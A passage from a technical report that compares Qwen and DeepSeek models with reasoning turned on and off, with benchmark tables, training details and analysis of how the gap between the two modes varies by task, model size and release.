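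The six smaller models were first trained on answers that larger models had generated in both modes. They then generated their own answers in one mode or the other, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. For Qwen3-8B, this second step raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 74.4 and took 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 and took 17,920 hours. Because the smaller models were trained to match the larger ones in both modes, they may also have inherited part of the larger models' accuracy gap between the modes.

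### The flags and the empty block

Users can put Qwen3's /think or /no_think flag in a message, and developers can put either one in the system prompt. In the third stage, thinking-off examples contained /no_think and an empty thinking block. Thinking-on examples contained /think, except for some with no flag, which taught the model to think by default. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random and trained the model to obey the latest one.

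Developers can also turn thinking off with a template setting that writes the empty thinking block for the model. According to Qwen's code repository, this setting strictly prevents thinking, whereas a flag works only if the model follows it. The team tested how well Qwen3-32B follows flags, using an in-house set of conversations containing random flags. The model scored 88.7% after the third training stage and 98.9% after the fourth. The template setting is therefore safer for measuring the accuracy gap, but it controls only the thinking block, and Qwen3-8B still writes words such as "wait" and "hmm" in its thinking-off answers.

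### Answering from unfinished thinking

The training examples contained either a complete thinking block or an empty one, but the trained models could still answer sensibly when software cut their thinking short. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this ability emerged from merging the thinking and non-thinking modes, without explicit training. Qwen3's thinking budgets depend on it, since a model that could not use incomplete reasoning would gain little from a limited budget.

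The team tested Qwen3-235B with a range of thinking budgets on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. Accuracy rose smoothly as the budget grew. The team expects further gains beyond 32,000 tokens but left testing this for later work. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the accuracy gap between thinking on and off therefore depends on the budget.

### What merging the modes did to each

The team also tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages, which shows how adding a thinking-off mode affected the existing thinking mode. Three of the tests below are the team's own: CounterFactQA uses questions with false premises, ToolUse checks tool calls, and LengthCtrl requires creative writing of a given length.

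| Benchmark | On, before merging | On, after merging | On, final | Off, after merging | Off, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
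| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |

With thinking on, the model got slightly worse at contest mathematics and programming and much better at almost everything else. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened its specialised skills, and says it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. The evidence for a loss is not strong, because even with 64 samples per question, each AIME score is uncertain by about a point, so the 1.9-point drop at merging could be chance. The LiveCodeBench score fell at both steps, which makes a small real loss more likely. Qwen3-235B's score on AIME 2024 rose slightly, from 85.1 after the reasoning stage to 85.7 in its final form.

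General reinforcement learning raised thinking-off scores by 4.2 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. The gap between the two modes on GPQA Diamond shrank from 18.6 points to 13.8, mostly because the thinking-off score improved. This suggests that part of the gap depends on how a developer trains the thinking-off mode.

LengthCtrl is the exception in the table. The final model scored 13.8 points lower with thinking on than off, and the gap was 14.3 points before the last stage. The report doesn't explain why, but thinking may distract the model from the length of its answer.

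### Scores by type of task

The table shows each model's score with thinking off, then with thinking on, and the gap in brackets. The number before "B" in a model's name is its total number of weights in billions. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its weights for each token, fewer than Qwen3-32B uses.

| Task and benchmark | 235B | 32B | 4B | 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 24.7 → 81.5 (56.8) | 20.2 → 72.9 (52.7) | 19.1 → 65.6 (46.5) | 2.6 → 15.1 (12.5) |
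| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.2 → 98.0 (6.8) | 88.6 → 97.2 (8.6) | 84.8 → 97.0 (12.2) | 55.2 → 77.6 (22.4) |
| Logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 37.7 → 80.3 (42.6) | 29.2 → 88.8 (59.6) | 35.2 → 81.0 (45.8) | 4.2 → 30.3 (26.1) |
| Other logic puzzles (AutoLogi) | 83.3 → 89.0 (5.7) | 78.5 → 87.3 (8.8) | 76.3 → 87.9 (11.6) | 37.4 → 61.6 (24.2) |
| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.3 → 70.7 (35.4) | 31.3 → 65.7 (34.4) | 21.3 → 54.2 (32.9) | 3.6 → 12.3 (8.7) |
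| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.9 → 71.1 (8.2) | 54.6 → 68.4 (13.8) | 41.7 → 55.9 (14.2) | 22.9 → 27.9 (5.0) |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 89.2 → 92.7 (3.5) | 85.7 → 90.9 (5.2) | 77.3 → 83.7 (6.4) | 44.6 → 55.6 (11.0) |
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 68.0 → 70.8 (2.8) | 63.0 → 70.3 (7.3) | 57.6 → 65.9 (8.3) | 44.1 → 46.4 (2.3) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.2 → 83.4 (0.2) | 83.2 → 85.0 (1.8) | 81.2 → 81.9 (0.7) | 54.5 → 59.2 (4.7) |
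| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 96.1 → 95.6 (−0.5) | 92.8 → 93.8 (1.0) | 66.2 → 76.6 (10.4) | 6.5 → 8.5 (2.0) |

The three larger models in the table have their biggest gaps on AIME, ZebraLogic and LiveCodeBench, and almost none on IFEval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gained far more on AIME than on IFEval. Qwen3-235B gained only 0.2 points on IFEval with almost 17 left to gain, so a ceiling effect does not explain the result.

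The gain from thinking can differ widely between benchmarks on the same subject. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-235B's score by 42.6 points on ZebraLogic and 5.7 on AutoLogi, both logic benchmarks. The model already scored 83.3 on AutoLogi with thinking off, so it had much less room to improve there.

The different LiveCodeBench prompts probably inflate those gaps, but the Codeforces results suggest that most of the benefit is real. Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's Codeforces rating from 1,387 to 2,056, or from above about 76% of human competitors to above about 98%, and the report describes no difference in prompts between the two modes for that test. Both ratings allowed up to eight attempts per problem, so they are not directly comparable to a single-attempt score.

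Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's mathematics scores by a similar amount on translated and original questions. On AIME 2024 questions translated into 55 languages, the model scored 32.4 with thinking off and 80.8 with it on, a gap of 48.4 points. The gap on the original questions was 45.6 points.

### How the gap varies with size

The answer depends on how hard the test is. Larger models have a wider gap on AIME and a narrower one on MATH-500.

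| Model | AIME 2025, points | AIME 2025, log-odds | MATH-500, points | MATH-500, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12.5 | 1.90 | 22.4 | 1.03 |
| 1.7B | 27.0 | 1.68 | 20.4 | 1.66 |
| 4B | 46.5 | 2.09 | 12.2 | 1.76 |
| 8B | 46.4 | 2.05 | 10.0 | 1.69 |
| 14B | 47.1 | 2.06 | 6.8 | 1.21 |
| 32B | 52.7 | 2.36 | 8.6 | 1.50 |
| 235B | 56.8 | 2.60 | 6.8 | 1.55 |

The smallest model fails most AIME questions in either mode, so the gap between its two scores cannot be large. From the 4B model to the 235B model, the score rises by 5.6 points with thinking off and by 15.9 points with thinking on. On these problems, most of a larger model's advantage appears only with thinking on.

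On MATH-500, thinking adds less than a third as many points to the 235B model's score as to the 0.6B model's. This is mainly because the large models have little room to improve: thinking removes more than three quarters of the 235B model's errors, compared with half of the 0.6B model's. In log-odds, the benefit of thinking grows moderately with model size on AIME but shows no steady trend above 0.6B on MATH-500.

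Other benchmarks are less regular. The GPQA gap is 14.2 points for the 4B model, 22.7 for the 8B and 9.2 for the 14B. The jump at 8B comes largely from an oddly low thinking-off score of 39.3, below the 4B model's 41.7, so comparing two neighbouring sizes on one benchmark can easily mislead. The 0.6B model's GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its small gap is weak evidence about whether thinking helps with science.

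### Finding information in long texts

Thinking slightly lowered Qwen3's scores on RULER, a test of retrieving information from texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B averaged 95.0 with thinking off and 92.2 with it on. Average losses for the six models tested ranged from 1.7 points for the 4B model to 5.0 for Qwen3-30B, which uses 3 billion weights per token. Thinking lowered the score in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and text length. The two exceptions were the 4B model at the two longest lengths.

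The team suggests that these tasks need little reasoning and that the thinking text may interfere with retrieval. But it also limited thinking to 8,192 tokens in this test, so some of the loss could come from thinking that was cut off. The published scores are not enough to separate the two causes.

### The July 2025 split

Alibaba abandoned the hybrid design less than three months after releasing it. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reported that the company announced an updated 235B model without a thinking mode on 21 July 2025. A thinking-only companion followed four days later. By 6 August, Alibaba had released similar pairs at 30B and 4B. The models without thinking have "Instruct-2507" in their names, and the others have "Thinking-2507". Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of the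 April design.

In a statement quoted by Nebius (2025), the Qwen team said that it had consulted the community and would train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible". The small losses in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode are consistent with that reason, but there was more room for improvement with thinking off. Willison noted that Qwen's own figures showed a significant improvement over the previous 235B model. The table compares the scores usually quoted for the new Instruct model with the old model's scores in both modes.

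| Benchmark | Old 235B, off | Instruct-2507 | Old 235B, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 37.7 | 95.0 | 80.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 88.7 | 83.4 |

On AIME, the Instruct model closed 45.6 points of the 56.8-point gap between the old model's two modes. On the other three tests, it scored higher than the old model did with thinking on. Much of the original gap on these benchmarks was therefore not an unavoidable result of leaving the thinking block empty.

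The new model may have gained accuracy partly by writing more of its working in the answer. Qwen's sample code allows replies of up to 16,384 tokens, enough for long calculations, though actual replies may be much shorter. Training can encourage this habit. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a method that trains a Qwen3 model with thinking off to imitate a copy of itself with thinking on. They attribute most of the method's reported gains in mathematics to the transfer of thinking-mode behaviour.

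The thinking models improved as well. The new model scored 81.1 on GPQA, up from 71.1 for the old thinking mode, according to the score table in *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507*, Unsloth's copy of the model. The MMLU-Pro score rose less, from 82.8 to 84.4. The new model also thinks for longer, according to Qwen's model card, so the GPQA gain may come partly from that and partly from better training.

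### Why the new pair has no on/off gap

On GPQA, Thinking-2507 scores 3.6 points higher than Instruct-2507, while the old hybrid scored 8.2 points higher with thinking on than off. Because the two new scores come from different weights, the smaller gap does not show that the benefit of thinking has shrunk.

Call the Instruct weights A and the Thinking weights B, and let S be the score for a given set of weights and mode. The published difference has two parts:

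S(B, on) − S(A, off) = [S(B, on) − S(B, off)] + [S(B, off) − S(A, off)]

The first bracket is a true gap, and the second is the effect of training the two models differently. Neither can be calculated from published scores, because B has no thinking-off mode. If B scored 70 on GPQA without thinking, its true gap would be 11.1 points, and the separate training would have made A 7.5 points better at answering directly. If B scored 77.5 without thinking, its true gap would be 3.6 points.

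Comparing the pair still shows how much accuracy a user gains by choosing the thinking model, but it cannot show how much either model depends on its own thinking.

Testers can also get the wrong model because of its name. In August 2025, the ordinary name for Qwen3-30B in Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, pointed to Thinking-2507, so someone who meant to test the April hybrid could have downloaded a model with only one mode.

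### Both modes in one model again

Qwen3.5, released in 2026, returned to the hybrid design. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* describes a flagship that combines both modes in one set of weights, with thinking on by default. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B has thinking off by default, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*, which reproduces the official model card.

Alibaba's testing conditions for the two modes also became more similar. The tests on the Qwen3.5-2B model card used the same penalty on repeated tokens in both modes, unlike the Qwen3 tests. The temperatures still differed slightly, at 0.6 with thinking on and 0.7 with it off for most tests.

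Qwen's cards for the 2B and 0.8B models list thinking-off scores in a separate section, alongside those of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-2507. Qwen3-1.7B is a true hybrid, so it allows a fair comparison between generations. The 4B scores in that section must belong to the Instruct model, because its Thinking counterpart cannot answer with thinking off. Subtracting them from a thinking-on score under the same short name would again compare two different models.

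*SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of simple operations on the characters in a text, compared Qwen3.6-27B with thinking on and off, using the same weights. Given one worked example in the prompt, the model scored 89.9% with thinking off and did worse with it on. The loss was clearest in recognising palindromes. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about the same in both modes. *SyntaxBench* attributes such losses to variation in format that long reasoning introduces on tasks the model can already do. The test accepts only exact matches, so some of the lost points may reflect the form of the answer.

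### Size and thinking in 3D reasoning

A 2026 test of 3D reasoning covers Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 27B. Most of its thirteen tasks show a model two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 cubes. The model might have to count the cubes or the distinct colours, or decide whether the object fits in a box. The researchers ran each model five times in each mode and allowed up to 1,024 thinking tokens. The table again shows the score with thinking off, then on, with the gap in brackets.

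| Qwen3.5 model | Average of 13 tasks | Counting colours | Counting cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 31.2 → 31.4 (0.2) | 6.0 → 19.8 (13.8) | 33.4 → 20.8 (−12.6) |
| 2B | 33.2 → 33.3 (0.1) | 24.4 → 25.8 (1.4) | 22.4 → 14.6 (−7.8) |
| 4B | 39.7 → 40.2 (0.5) | 20.2 → 43.8 (23.6) | 34.0 → 28.6 (−5.4) |
| 9B | 40.7 → 43.4 (2.7) | 11.0 → 45.2 (34.2) | 32.2 → 33.2 (1.0) |
| 27B | 46.8 → 48.6 (1.8) | 45.2 → 57.2 (12.0) | 39.8 → 24.2 (−15.6) |

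Thinking barely changed the average at any model size. The 4B model did worse with thinking on eight of the thirteen tasks, but a large gain in counting colours left its average half a point higher. The 27B model did better on eight tasks and worse on four, for an average gain of 1.8 points. The 9B model gained the most, followed by the 27B model, and the three smaller models gained somewhat less.

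The smallest models also do too poorly on these tasks for their results to be very informative. Always giving the most common answer to each task would score 36.7% on average, more than the 0.8B and 2B models scored with thinking on or off.

The differences between tasks are much larger. Thinking raised accuracy at counting colours by an average of 13.9 points across the twelve open models in the study. A model can list the colours it sees and then count the list. Counting cubes requires it to work out which cubes appear in both views, and Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell by 15.6 points when it reasoned about this in words.

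More thinking did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the thinking budget for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the models' average score on colour counting rose from 49.0% without thinking to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens, then levelled off. Their average on cube counting fell from 37.4% without thinking to 19.8% with 4,096 tokens. The researchers also annotated samples of the models' reasoning. Of the 44 samples that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the image. The models often carried an early mistake through the rest of their reasoning.

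The thinking-on prompts also told the models how to break each task into steps, while the thinking-off prompts were shorter, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of thinking. The colour-counting gain may be partly due to those instructions. The budget results are harder to explain that way, since cube counting remained below its thinking-off score at every budget tested.

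## DeepSeek from V3.1 to V4

DeepSeek released its first hybrid reasoning model, V3.1, in August 2025, a few weeks after Alibaba abandoned the hybrid design. DeepSeek published scores with thinking on and off for both V3.1 and the April 2026 preview of V4. Both sets of scores include the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions, on which the gap between the two modes grew from 5.2 points to 17.2.

### V3.1 in both modes

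Before V3.1, DeepSeek offered separate models for direct answers (V3) and thinking (R1). V3.1 does both with one set of 671 billion weights. The scores below come from DeepSeek's model card. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Off | On | Gap in points | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 50.7 | 2.36 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.8 | 88.4 | 38.6 | 2.04 |
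| AIME 2024 | 66.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 | 1.93 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.4 | 74.8 | 18.4 | 0.83 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 68.4 | 76.3 | 7.9 | 0.40 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.9 | 80.1 | 5.2 | 0.30 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.8 | 93.7 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.7 | 84.8 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

Contest mathematics has the largest gaps by either measure, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3. Thinking raised V3.1's MMLU-Pro score by only 1.1 of the 16.3 points still available, so a ceiling effect does not explain the small gain. The GPQA gap is small enough to be uncertain, since its unpaired standard error would be about 4.2 points if each score came from a single run.

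Combining two models into one did little visible harm to either mode. With thinking off, V3.1 beat the March 2025 version of V3 on seven of the eight tests, and with thinking on, it beat the May 2025 version of R1 on six. The Qwen team, by contrast, saw small losses in contest mathematics and programming when it merged its modes. DeepSeek gave V3.1 a lot of extra training on long documents before merging, and this training may have hidden a similar loss.

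The older R1 and V3, which have separate weights, scored 81.0 and 68.4 on GPQA, a difference of 12.6 points. The gap between V3.1's two modes is only 5.2 points because its thinking-off score is 6.5 points higher than V3's and its thinking-on score is slightly lower than R1's. The comparison with V4 therefore starts from a model with an unusually good thinking-off score on this test.

### Why the software-agent rows have only one score

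V3.1's model card gives scores for three tests of software agents with thinking off only: 66.0 on SWE-bench Verified, 54.5 on a multilingual version of it, and 31.3 on Terminal-Bench. The thinking-on scores are missing because V3.1's tool formats support coding agents only with thinking off, so their absence does not show that thinking failed to help. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the card gives only a thinking-on score, 30.0.

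Scores from the older models suggest that thinking might not have helped much with tool use at the time. R1, which always thinks, scored 44.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.7 on Terminal-Bench, while V3 scored 45.4 and 13.3. R1 was far ahead of V3 in contest mathematics, so its thinking was strong but did not carry over to tool use. However, the two models have different weights, and R1 may not have been trained to use tools at all.

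DeepSeek then trained reasoning and tool use together. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company began with examples that combined both in a single transcript, then generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also changed how much of the model's earlier thinking stays in the conversation. V3.1's template removes it. V3.2 keeps it from one tool result to the next but discards it when the user sends a new message, and V4 keeps all of it as long as tools are in use. Some agent programs, such as Terminus, send tool results as user messages, which may cause V4 to lose its earlier thinking. DeepSeek recommends turning thinking off with such programs. V3.1's Terminal-Bench score came from Terminus, whereas DeepSeek tested V4 with its own agent software.

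### V4's three effort levels

The V4 preview came in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek calls the mode without thinking Non-think and the two thinking modes High and Max. Only Max adds an instruction to reason exhaustively.

DeepSeek varied more than the thinking setting in its knowledge and reasoning tests. It allowed about 8,000 tokens for the question and reply together with thinking off, 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max. On mathematics, the thinking-off and High runs used the same prompt, which told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the model could show its working even with thinking off, within the 8,000 tokens. V4-Pro at Max received a different mathematics prompt that also required a rigorous proof of the answer. The comparison between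 off and High is therefore cleaner on the mathematics tests, because the prompt stayed the same.

The table gives V4-Pro's scores from DeepSeek's model card. Apex is a set of contest problems chosen because leading models had failed to solve them, and Apex Shortlist is an easier companion set. MRCR and CorpusQA test how well a model uses long texts, here up to a million tokens. SimpleQA-Verified and Chinese-SimpleQA consist of short factual questions, and Toolathlon tests how well a model works with many software tools.

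| Benchmark | Off | High | Max | Gap, off to Max | Share of gap reached at High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 81.0 | 94% |
| HMMT 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 63.5 | 98% |
| MRCR 1M | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 38.8 | 99% |
| Apex | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 71% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 36.7 | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 89% |
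| CorpusQA 1M | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 26.4 | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 17.2 | 94% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 12.9 | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 8.8 | 48% |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | 75.8 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 8.6 | 22% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 7.0 | 83% |
| Toolathlon | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 | 5.5 | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 91% |

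Most of the accuracy gain comes from moving from no thinking to High. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 94.0 on HMMT at High can gain at most six points at Max. The pattern remains in log-odds, which account for the ceiling. Moving from no thinking to High raises the log-odds by 3.52 on HMMT and 4.06 on Apex Shortlist, while moving from High to Max adds 0.24 and 0.45.

Factual recall is the clearest exception. On SimpleQA-Verified, V4-Pro gained 1.2 points from turning thinking on at High and another 11.7 from moving to Max. The pattern is similar but weaker on Chinese-SimpleQA. DeepSeek notes that more effort improves its models' scores on knowledge tests but gives no reason for the jump at Max. The instruction to test every hypothesis may make the model recall several candidate answers and compare them. V4-Flash's gains on SimpleQA-Verified were more evenly split,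 with 5.8 points from High and another 5.2 from Max.

The second step is larger on Apex because its problems are hard enough for the extra thinking to help, and V4-Pro was far from a perfect score at High. On Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, the two steps add about the same amount, but both gains are small.

Both V4 models scored higher at Max than with thinking off on every agent test that has both scores, but the gaps are modest compared with those in mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro scored 7.0 points higher, with an unpaired standard error of about 2.6. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, by contrast, did slightly worse on terminal tasks with thinking on, perhaps because they reason more in the text between their commands.

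### Comparing the two releases

Only two tests allow a comparison of gaps between V3.1 and V4. The table uses V4-Pro at Max for the thinking-on score.

| Benchmark | V3.1 | V4-Pro | Can the gaps be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74.9 → 80.1 (5.2) | 72.9 → 90.1 (17.2) | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.7 → 84.8 (1.1) | 82.9 → 87.5 (4.6) | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.4 → 74.8 (18.4) | 56.8 → 93.5 (36.7) | Doubtful: the question sets may differ |
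| HMMT | 33.5 → 84.2 (50.7) | 31.7 → 95.2 (63.5) | No: 2025 contest against 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.0, off only | 73.6 → 80.6 (7.0) | No: one V3.1 score is missing |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9, on only | 7.7 → 37.7 (30.0) | No: one V3.1 score is missing |
| Terminal-Bench | 31.3, off only | 59.1 → 67.9 (8.8) | No: the test changed and one score is missing |

From V3.1 to V4-Pro, the GPQA gap between thinking on and off grew by 12.0 points, because the thinking-on score rose by 10.0 and the thinking-off score fell by 2.0. In log-odds, the gap roughly quadrupled, from 0.30 to 1.22. Thinking removed about a fifth of V3.1's errors and nearly two thirds of V4-Pro's. The gap is similar with High instead of Max, at 16.2 points, or 1.11 in log-odds.

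If each of the four scores came from a single run, the unpaired standard error of the 12-point change would be about 5.7 points. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The true error is probably smaller because all four scores come from the same questions. The 2.0-point fall in the thinking-off score is well within the noise, so it is safer to say that V4-Pro with thinking off was no better than V3.1 than to say it was worse.

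The MMLU-Pro results support the same conclusion with much less noise, since the full test has about 12,000 questions. The gap between thinking on and off grew by only 3.5 points, but the standard error of that change would be about 0.7 points on that many questions. In log-odds, the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.37. V4-Flash's GPQA gap of 16.9 points also supports this conclusion.

LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so a score depends on which ones the tester used. According to V3.1's model card, DeepSeek tested it on problems from August 2024 to May 2025, but DeepSeek identifies V4's set only as version 6 of the benchmark. The two sets may overlap heavily or even be identical. V4-Pro scores almost the same as V3.1 with thinking off and 18.7 points higher with thinking on. This fits the GPQA result but adds little evidence, because the question sets may differ. The HMMT questions certainly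 changed, which may explain much of the difference between the two models' gaps between thinking on and off. Changing only the year of the AIME moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by almost as much.

Outside testers found GPQA scores for V4-Pro close to DeepSeek's. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which reprints results from Artificial Analysis, gives the thinking-off score as "717%", evidently 71.7% with the decimal point missing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured 90% at maximum effort. The gap between these scores is about 18 points, compared with 17.2 in DeepSeek's results. The two testers may have used different settings, so this is only a rough check, but it makes an error in DeepSeek's table unlikely.

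On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 74% at maximum effort, which is 6.6 points below DeepSeek's own result and almost equal to DeepSeek's score with thinking off. Changing the tester, and probably the agent software, lowered the score about as much as turning thinking off.

### How DeepSeek trained the thinking-off mode

V4's modes come from separate specialist models. For each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm Qwen also used. It trained a different specialist for each level of effort, with its own context window and length penalty. A length penalty lowers the reward for a long reply, so a strong penalty trains the model to reach its answer in fewer tokens.

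DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists in one model through on-policy distillation. The combined model, called the student, writes its own reply to a training prompt. At each position in that reply, a specialist computes the probability it would have given to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity to minimise as

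L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight in the mixture. The divergence D_KL is the student's probability for a token times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the specialist's, summed over all possible next tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, the student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. This method corrects the student at every token, whereas a reward for a right answer gives one number for the whole reply.

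The thinking-off mode thus had its own teachers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states more explicitly that every specialist area covered both modes and that different models generated the long reasoning and the direct answers. V4 adapted that procedure and replaced the final round of reinforcement learning with distillation. In Qwen3, the thinking-off mode was added only after the intensive training on hard problems, which may have widened the gap between modes. DeepSeek gave its thinking-off mode more attention and still had a gap of over 60 points on HMMT.

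The behavior rewarded in training may matter more than the amount of training. DeepSeek describes the thinking-off mode as giving fast, intuitive responses for routine, low-risk work. If the specialist models for this mode were trained with a strong length penalty, they would have learned to write little visible working, and the student model would have learned the same from them. This is conjecture, because DeepSeek has not published the size of the penalty for each mode.

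The flat thinking-off scores are more puzzling given the scores of the base models, which had not yet had any of this training. V4-Pro's base model scored 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, against 65.5 for V3.2's, which DeepSeek built by training V3.1's base model further. It also led by 8.9 points on SuperGPQA, a larger graduate-level test. Yet V4-Pro with thinking off did no better than V3.1 on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. Something after pre-training kept the base model's gains from showing up in the thinking-off scores. Training for brevity could have caused this, and so could the tests' 8,000-token limit, although few multiple-choice answers should need that many tokens.

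### The smaller model ahead with thinking off

V4-Flash has less than a fifth as many weights as V4-Pro, but it did better on contest mathematics with thinking off.

| Benchmark | Flash, off | Pro, off | Flash, High | Pro, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 | 40.8 | 31.7 | 91.9 | 94.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 41.9 | 35.3 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Apex Shortlist | 9.3 | 9.2 | 72.1 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 72.9 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
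| LiveCodeBench | 55.2 | 56.8 | 88.4 | 89.8 |

The HMMT result alone is weak evidence, because the contest has only about 30 questions and the standard error of the difference between two single runs would be about 12 points. On IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-style problems, the difference is 6.6 points in the same direction, with a standard error of about 3.4. Flash's advantage is probably real but confined to mathematics. Flash was slightly behind on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, and with thinking at High it was behind on all five tests.

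DeepSeek does not comment on the reversal. Differences between the base models do not easily explain it, since Pro's scored 64.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Flash's scored 57.4, though Flash's was ahead by 1.3 and 2.7 points on two sets of easier problems.

The length of the visible working is a more promising explanation. Flash may write more steps in its thinking-off answers, perhaps because its specialists had a weaker length penalty. Alternatively, Pro may write so much that it more often reaches the 8,000-token limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit could distinguish between these explanations. Pro's score would rise if its answers were being cut off, and stay the same if it was writing too little. DeepSeek has released the weights of both models, so anyone with enough hardware could run the test.

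On HMMT, Pro gained 62.3 points from thinking off to High, and Flash gained 51.1. Of the 11.2-point difference, 9.1 points come from Pro scoring lower than Flash with thinking off. In Qwen3, the AIME gap between thinking on and off also grew with model size, but the larger models scored higher in both modes and gained more with thinking on, so treating the two cases as the same effect of size would be a mistake.

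### Long documents

With thinking off, V4-Pro scored 38.8 points lower on MRCR and 26.4 points lower on CorpusQA, both tests of long texts. V4-Flash scored 41.2 and 45.0 points lower. Qwen3, however, scored slightly higher with thinking off on RULER, another long-text test.

The tasks are probably part of the reason. In MRCR, the model must reproduce one particular passage out of several similar ones in a long conversation, such as the second poem on a given subject. With thinking on, it can list and count the candidates before it starts copying, which is hard to do once it has begun the answer. CorpusQA contains questions about large collections of documents, and answering them may require combining many facts. Much of RULER, by contrast, only requires finding a stated item and repeating it.

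Training could also have contributed. DeepSeek used a different context window for each mode during reinforcement learning but does not give the sizes. If the thinking-off window was as short as the 8,000 tokens used in its reasoning tests, the model was not trained on long documents in that mode at this stage. That limit cannot have applied to the long-document tests, because the documents would not have fitted.

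The two explanations imply different results on shorter texts. If the difficulty is sorting through similar passages, turning thinking off should lower accuracy substantially even in a text of 10,000 tokens. If the cause is training, the loss should be small at that length and grow as texts get longer. DeepSeek plots V4's MRCR scores by length, and they are stable up to 128,000 tokens and lower beyond that, but the plot does not separate the effect of thinking.

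On CorpusQA, thinking also removed most of the larger model's advantage. With thinking off, Pro scored 20.1 points higher than Flash. At High, Flash led by 2.8 points, and at Max, Pro led by 1.5.

### Releases since the preview

In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek replaced the V4 preview with two final versions, V4-Flash-0731 and V4-Pro-0813. The official model card for the Pro version, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, lists one score for each model on each test and no scores with thinking off. The thinking levels also change to low, high and max.

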